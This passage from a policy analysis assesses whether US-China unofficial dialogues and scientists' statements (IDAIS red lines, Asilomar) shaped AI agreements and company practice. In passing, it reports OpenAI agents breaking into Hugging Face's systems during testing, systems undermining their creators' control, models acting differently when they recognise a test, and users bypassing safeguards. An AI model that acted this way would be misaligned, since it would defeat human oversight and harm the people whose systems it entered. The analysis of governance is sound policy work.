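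Others credit the official talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the May 2024 meeting in Geneva produced the nuclear agreement later that year, and does not mention Track II when discussing the agreement. Kimmel also says the two governments singled out nuclear command and control as an area for work in 2024. Neither source shows how the official talks led to the agreement, so this explanation has much the same gap as Shanahan's.

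Unofficial talks probably made the statement somewhat easier to reach, because the subject was sensitive and experts from both countries had discussed it in detail. But the evidence does not support the claim that the statement was "only possible" because of these talks. The US already had the policy and had publicly asked China to match it, and the two governments were in direct contact.

### Two other claims from the Biden years

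Beran's account of the military contacts is stronger evidence than Shanahan's claim, because she told NPR what her own side had done while she was on the National Security Council. Shanahan left the Defense Department around 2020 and was describing an effect on other people's decisions. Beran is the incoming president of NCUSCR, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she has a reason to speak well of them. But she also claims less than Shanahan, crediting the unofficial talks only with carrying ideas that came from the government.

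The third claim is that Track II talks helped get AI onto the leaders' agenda. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop, again anonymously, that AI "probably" would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit without Track II. The participant argued that AI is so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders, and that experts could help by telling former colleagues over a beer how the talks had gone.

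That account is plausible, but AI could have reached the summit agenda in many other ways. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks about two weeks earlier. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had discussed AI with Xi in person that year, and classifies the conversation as Track II. If that classification is right, the most influential unofficial contact of 2023 may have come through one famous man's access to Xi rather than a series of expert meetings.

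### The official talks of May 2024

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had already met at least nine times. Hass, who takes part in that dialogue, later called the official talks "shambolic", which suggests that years of expert dialogue had not prepared the two governments well for them.

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts to the meeting, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department led China's delegation, with support from the science ministry and several regulators. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks, but China seems to have treated the meeting as part of steadying the whole relationship, much as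 it had treated climate talks. The conversation turned to politics and trade. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports.

In their public summaries, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but diplomats describe most meetings in such terms. The talks produced no joint statement or project.

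The Brookings essay, written in the weeks before the meeting, suggested that officials discuss how to avoid accidental military escalation, AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens, and deepfake videos. It also expressed hope that official and unofficial talks would "inform one another". The two delegations still arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for. The military group had better contacts with officials than most, since its American members met Pentagon staff before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. But the White House and the State Department led the Geneva talks, so the group's Pentagon contacts may not have helped much.

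The Geneva talks lacked ordinary diplomatic preparation. Officials in each government needed to phone their counterparts, settle the agenda and find out who was coming. Outside experts can recommend this work but cannot do it for officials. Defenders of Track II can argue that the talks would have gone even worse without the experts, and nobody can rule that out.

The worse the official Geneva talks went, the less likely it is that they produced the nuclear statement, and the more unofficial Track II talks may have influenced it. Both could have contributed little only if the leaders' own staff settled the matter separately before Lima.

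### The talks of 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped for about two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, and he mentioned Mythos in the same answer.

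Experts had asked for such a dialogue. The delegates who met in Beijing in October 2025 recommended official talks on AI safety. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called at Davos for the official talks to resume, according to AI Safety in China. No official has said that either request made a difference. Mythos is a better explanation, because the governments acted only after the model appeared, though experts had been asking for some time.

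Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began about 18 weeks after it. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he would lead the American side in September in the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion in one sentence.

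According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 round of talks, but trade teams now coordinate AI because they already meet often. The analysis concluded that the talks would probably focus more on trade questions such as export controls as a result. Members of the best-known AI dialogues come largely from national security, and their former colleagues work at the Pentagon or the White House. Dialogues about the economy may now have more useful contacts for influencing the negotiators, even if their members know less about AI safety.

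Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese summary, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American side calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met.

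Of the 2026 results, the incident channel is the most likely to have come from experts. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre and Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue. In May she called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". On 3 September, three weeks before the summit, she suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the governments begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. The leaders then agreed to something very similar.

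But it would have been surprising if no expert had proposed it. Suppose there are 20 steps that the two governments could realistically take, and that each of 12 dialogues recommends five of them at random. The chance that no dialogue recommends a particular step is 0.75¹², or about 3%. Even if the governments chose a step for their own reasons, there would be about a 97% chance that some dialogue had already recommended it. Real dialogues copy each other's ideas, which lowers the figure, but they also favour the steps that governments are most likely to take, which raises it. A match between a recommendation and a later agreement is therefore weak evidence that the dialogue led to the agreement, unless the recommendation was unusual or very detailed.

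The idea was not unusual. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication in May. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain them. After that incident, officials hardly needed a Track II meeting to see why the two governments might want a direct way to contact each other.

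By mid-November the channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because the Chinese military did not answer an established crisis line during the 2023 balloon incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions" that the technology makes, while the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during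 a battle would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. On the day of the meeting, Trump also publicly opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

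Experts had discussed this issue beforehand, too. By early 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate "under appropriate human oversight or control". There is no public evidence that this agreement reached anyone who prepared the Shenzhen meeting. In May, Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, had proposed building on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for assessing risk. The leaders instead extended the statement's principle to conventional weapons, without detailed rules.

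The unofficial groups may be more useful now than they were before the meeting, because someone has to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human must do to be "involved". The military AI group spent years comparing what each country means by an autonomous weapon, and Shanahan recalls that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions on paper. If wording from that group appears in a written version of the Shenzhen agreement, it will be much better evidence of influence than anything from 2024. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

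### What former officials think is possible

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups what a government dialogue on AI safety could achieve: seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work or AI safety. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks).

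The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, the freely available code on which many other programs depend. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

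- limiting the help that AI models could give to someone making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three overlap heavily. Kimmel thinks they did well because people can discuss them in technical terms and because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

The sample is tiny, so one person's rating can decide whether a topic passes the 50% line. If a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, counts as 50%, the seven ratings must total at least 22 for a topic to pass. A topic with exactly 22 would fall back to 50% if one person lowered their rating by one point. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals. All seven officials were American, so the poll doesn't show what Chinese officials would accept.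 Nuclear risk may have scored well because the two governments had already reached an agreement on it.

The difference between the groups runs in the same direction on nearly all 12 topics, which makes it look more reliable. But this is much weaker evidence than 12 separate results would be, because one optimistic person in a group of six can raise the group's average on every topic. People who believe talks can work are also more likely to join a Track II dialogue. Former officials have their own bias, because they have sat through many talks that failed.

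Some of Kimmel's topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looked for common ground in documents rather than through meetings. They compared 44 documents by governments and companies in the two countries, collected in April 2024, and rated how far the two sides described the same risks. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. The documents predate Trump's return to office, and the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement.

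Even so, the study challenges the common defence that private meetings help the two sides discover common ground. If researchers can find this much agreement by reading public documents, discovering it is probably not the hard part. The former officials' low scores suggest the same thing. Most of the topics look sensible on paper, but people who have negotiated with China don't expect the governments to get far with them.

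### What experts cannot supply

Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that Track II talks need some support from both governments. He thinks leadership is needed now but sees only "a vacuum". He believes unofficial talks can gain time and prepare for new contacts, but cannot replace leaders.

Xiao makes a similar point from the Chinese side, describing an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments hold the power to decide. She thinks the main obstacles to agreement are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions, including at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. She also asks governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round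 of talks, which participants in expert meetings cannot promise on their behalf. The US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

How much this matters depends on what the governments want from each other. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Both sides would have to make concessions, which only their leaders can do. MacCarthy and Schonander would settle for regular exchanges between technical officials about how to test models and reduce specific risks. Neither side's safety measures would depend on the other's. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also doubts that arms control is the right model for now, partly because the data it would need do not exist. He spoke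 at an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Experts can contribute much more to the modest version. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the same event that the two sides compare notes on building secure test environments and on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Engineers can explain these methods without any government making a concession, though some could also help a rival build stronger systems. Even these exchanges need permission, at least in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings said it matters to have a "green light from the top" there before people begin to talk.

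A proposal can also fail because of who makes it. In September 2026, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and NPR reports that the idea was poorly received in China. A country that is behind has good reason to distrust a call to slow down from a competitor that is ahead. The companies might have learned to expect that reaction through private talks.

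### Delegates who are close to their government

Chinese participants' ties to the state are one of the main reasons to hold these talks. Scholars at leading Chinese universities and state think tanks often have easier access to officials than American professors, who may struggle to get a meeting at the Treasury to pass on a good idea they heard in Beijing. The Communist Party's International Department co-hosted the Track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026, so Americans who spoke there could be sure that the Party heard them.

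The same ties make it harder to know what a Chinese delegate's words mean. A proposal could be a personal opinion, a message from a ministry or an attempt to see how the Americans react. At one session of the military AI talks, a man the former American official described as a Chinese official said that weapons needed to be 75% safe. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the cost was "One dead American?" The former official told DefenseScoop that the man may have been joking. An American listener would have no good way to tell whether the remark was just a bad joke or a hint about how much risk the Chinese military would accept.

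Close ties can also make an admission more informative. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that he had heard from Beijing that AI is moving faster than the Chinese government can keep up with. This is stronger evidence than the same complaint from Americans about Washington, which is so common that it means little. Chinese speakers risk something by criticising their government, unless the government wanted them to say it.

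Some of the pressure also comes from the American side. Xiao writes that researchers from both countries now have fewer chances to meet, and that they should be able to attend without fearing that later travel or academic exchanges will become harder. Hosts can keep remarks confidential but cannot protect a Chinese scientist from a visa refusal or an American one from questions about loyalty.

Governments may also value the talks for reasons largely unrelated to agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI. She asked why the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was talking about official dialogue, but her reasoning also applies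 to unofficial meetings whose members brief their governments. The *South China Morning Post* printed her remark, so Chinese officials can read it, and a delegate who has read it will probably say less about the weaknesses of China's AI systems.

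## Have scientists' private meetings on AI risk changed rules or company practice?

Most US-China dialogues on AI leave few written records that outsiders can trace. Some scientists' meetings are just as private but end in a signed public statement, so anyone can check whether later laws and company policies include what it demanded. One Chinese laboratory's voluntary safety framework closely resembles what the scientists asked for, but there is no good evidence that any of their statements led to a binding rule.

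### The 23 principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its invitation-only AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Its staff had read earlier reports on AI, listed the views they found and condensed them into draft principles. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), published by the institute, reports that the staff then surveyed the attendees in advance and rewrote the draft. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. In a final survey, participants gave their views on every version, and the institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

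The Asilomar discussion was only partly private. Conference policy discouraged detailed reports of who said what, according to a blogger's account, Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). The Future of Life Institute posted videos and slides only if the speaker approved.

A 90% threshold favours principles that don't require anyone to do anything specific. The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify how they should cooperate or what counts as corner-cutting. Elon Musk signed the principles and founded another competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, and nobody could tell from the text whether that was a breach.

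People also signed for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should not assume any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. But he told the institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He said he was much more worried about job losses, so it would be wrong to read his signature as a warning about superintelligence.

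The list of signatories grew to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. In 2023 it considered a second resolution, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "virtually identical" to the first. The Future of Life Institute celebrated the first endorsement in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) but conceded that the principles created no enforceable rules. Officials had taken up the text, which is the third of the five results set out earlier, but had not required anyone to behave differently.

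It is hard to name a company decision that would have been different without the principles. They may have had more effect on later statements. The twenty-second principle was that systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures." Seven years later, a group including two signatories of the principles, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a much firmer rule on the same subject.

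### Five dialogues and what they asked for

Bengio and Russell founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The first meeting took place near Oxford just before the Bletchley summit, and four more followed.

| Meeting | Main worry | Main demands |
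|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated research and regulation, with a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five "red lines", registration of the largest models, a third of research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that could come at any time | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on checking other countries' claims |
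| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive their developers | Safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI for attacks | Testing before release, limits on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The Oxford row draws on CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Over time, the scientists' demands became less sweeping and more practical. In Beijing they wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and in Venice they asked for "a significant fraction" of global spending. In their London statement, they named no share and instead asked for specific measures, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

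They also came to see the risks as more immediate. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In London, they predicted that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

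The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Packard Foundation's grants page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, another foundation, lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's wider work on AI policy.

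The organisers publish each statement with its signatories' names. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories for the Beijing statement, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but his signatures did not commit the company to anything.

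In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives straight after agreeing on it. In Venice, they presented it to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers mention no equivalent session with the US government. If the dialogues influence officials at all, they probably influence Chinese officials more than American ones.

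### Where the red lines went

The Beijing meeting produced the demand that is easiest to follow. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of making copies of itself, or of becoming more powerful, unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
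- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is weak evidence because officials are usually polite to famous visitors.

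The most promising lead is a risk framework for developers that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the framework sets red lines for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, hacking, and biological and chemical risks. These cover four of the five subjects on the Beijing list. The laboratory also tested 18 models for signs that they had crossed the lines, a step the scientists had left for later.

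The framework matches the scientists' statements more distinctively in its design, which pairs each red line with early warning indicators, than in its list of dangers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, had called for "early-warning thresholds" to show that a model was getting close to a red line, and two researchers from the laboratory signed it. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had publicly proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the scientists may have borrowed the idea from the laboratory. His proposal came four months after the Beijing meeting, which makes a link to the Beijing statement plausible, but no public document confirms it.

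The lines are harder to find in the promises of Chinese companies. By July 2025, 22 firms had signed voluntary commitments covering areas such as safety testing and data security. The text mentions risks in "frontier fields" but does not specify them. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-affiliated institute that promotes these commitments, signed the Shanghai statement. But the new version of the commitments came out a day after the dialogue ended, so a later revision would be a fairer test of whether the two signatories influenced the text.

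Western companies' safety frameworks cover some of the same dangers, but this is little evidence that the dialogues influenced them. The Venice statement describes its proposals as building on companies' existing "responsible scaling policies", in which developers promise stricter precautions as their models become more capable. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, six months before the Beijing meeting. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Zhipu AI was among them, and its chief executive had signed the red lines two months earlier. But the companies could choose their own thresholds, which is much less than the scientists had asked for.

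Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, used the Seoul summit to argue for international red lines, but no binding agreement followed. Other groups have since drawn up their own lists of red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a 2025 meeting in Athens, includes loss of control, weapons and hacking, and adds subjects such as children's safety and human rights. A longer list probably attracts more supporters but would be harder for governments to agree on.

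Chinese policy has moved in the scientists' direction. Yao and two other signatories, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, help lead China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China introduced it in February 2025, five months after the Venice statement urged states to fund such institutes. But Britain and the United States already had them, which gave China another reason to want one. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the Chinese body's handling of domestic and geopolitical difficulties to shape discussion of advanced AI risks in China and abroad.

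In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, his first known mention of the danger. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, warns that it is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean. If he did, he could have heard the idea outside the scientists' dialogues. For example, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that systems which train themselves could escape human control. He is not listed among the signatories of the first four dialogues.

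### Have companies stayed behind the lines?

The red lines on copying, hacking and deception forbid abilities, so a company could cross one just by building a system with that ability. This makes the line on cyberattacks the easiest to check. The London statement, which Tsinghua University (2026) published in full, says AI systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. At least some companies appear to have built the ability that the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid. Whether the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face crossed the line depends on how much damage it did.

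The evidence on weapons is nearly as worrying. The London statement cites controlled studies in which AI substantially helped people plan virus experiments, compared with using the internet alone. It also reports that people routinely bypass models' safeguards. Planning an experiment falls short of designing a weapon, so the studies do not prove that a system has crossed the line.

The wording of the remaining lines makes it hard to judge whether a system has crossed them. An AI system might do most of the work of building its successor without breaking the first rule, as long as people approved it and helped. In the rules on power and deception, the words "unduly" and "consistently" leave much room for argument. The Beijing scientists knew that their lines needed precise tests and asked for those tests to be ready before any system came close to crossing one.

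Companies have instead tried to control who can use dangerous abilities. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected institutions, then opened it to the public after adding safeguards. The London signatories recommended much the same approach, with early access for trusted defenders and identity checks for other users. They met ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the company's practice preceded their advice.

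The London statement asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, backed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It does not mention red lines and, unlike the Beijing statement, accepts that companies will build systems with these abilities. It also concentrates on non-state attackers, a danger that Trump and Xi's governments agreed to address about a month later, though probably more because of Mythos than because of the scientists.

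### Two more open ways to reach agreement

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), which summarises the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report also names its civil society and industry reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

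The Singapore Consensus has a narrower purpose. More than 100 experts from 11 countries met in April 2025 to agree on what safety researchers should study, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The resulting text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers subjects such as measuring risk and assessing whether people might lose control of a system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names staff from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, CAICT and the UN Development Programme, among others.

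| | International Dialogues | Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 19 to 32 signatories at the first four meetings | Over 100 experts, plus official advisers | Over 100 experts in 2025 |
| Product | Demands | A summary of evidence | Research priorities |
| Disagreement | The statements record no dissent | The text can describe weak or conflicting evidence | The subject avoids many policy disputes |
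| Speed | Days | About a year per edition | Weeks in 2025 |
| Official use | Briefings, mostly in China | Governments commissioned it | A government institute published the 2026 edition |

Each format involves a trade-off. The London scientists could respond to Mythos within two weeks, whereas the Safety Report had come out two months before Anthropic announced the model. But an official who wants to know how strong the evidence is will learn much more from the report than from a statement a few pages long. The Singapore experts could include more companies and institutions, partly because a research agenda doesn't call for anyone to stop selling a product.

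Governments may not endorse a report even when their officials are involved in it. The United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, according to Equitable Futures' critical commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. Tse cited an earlier edition in Seoul when he argued for red lines, so people making demands elsewhere can at least use the report as evidence.

The three efforts also share people. Hu Naying of CAICT and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum signed the Shanghai statement and appear in the 2026 Singapore text. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and helped found the dialogues. An official who finds the same warning in all three expert texts should not treat them as independent opinions.

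The UN held a much more open consultation before its July 2026 AI meeting, drawing over 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments' top priority was help with building countries' AI capacity. Scientists' statements about safety may therefore reflect wide concern without addressing what many governments most want to negotiate.

### What a signature tells the other side

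Critics can say that a joint statement proves little because the organisers invited people who already agreed, and the lists of signatories support this objection. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public about AI before the first dialogue whose published signatories include them both.

Defenders can accept this and argue that the statements work by informing outsiders, whether or not anyone in the room changes their mind. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that most influential Chinese experts seriously fear losing control of AI. If they do, a joint statement is 90% likely to appear. If they don't, organisers who pick the guests can still find enough worried people 60% of the time. After seeing a statement, the official should raise the estimate to

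(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

That is a small change. Suppose instead that the statement is signed by people the organisers could not easily replace, such as advisers the Chinese government relies on, and that these people would sign only 20% of the time if the fear were not widespread. The estimate then rises to about 66%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few well-placed signatories can be stronger evidence than a long list of names.

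By this standard, the Chinese signatures are fairly informative. The signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute. They signed a public statement, in Chinese as well as English, that their own government could read. This makes their concern more believable than a private remark would, although it does not show that China's leaders share it.

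The Chinese government can learn less from the Western signatories. Bengio and Hinton work in Canada, and no serving American official is among the Shanghai signatories. The signatures show that prominent Western scientists are frightened, which was already well known, but not whether the US government would accept limits on American companies.

The organisers could make future statements more informative by publishing how many participants declined to sign, because a list of 32 names doesn't show whether 33 or 60 people attended.
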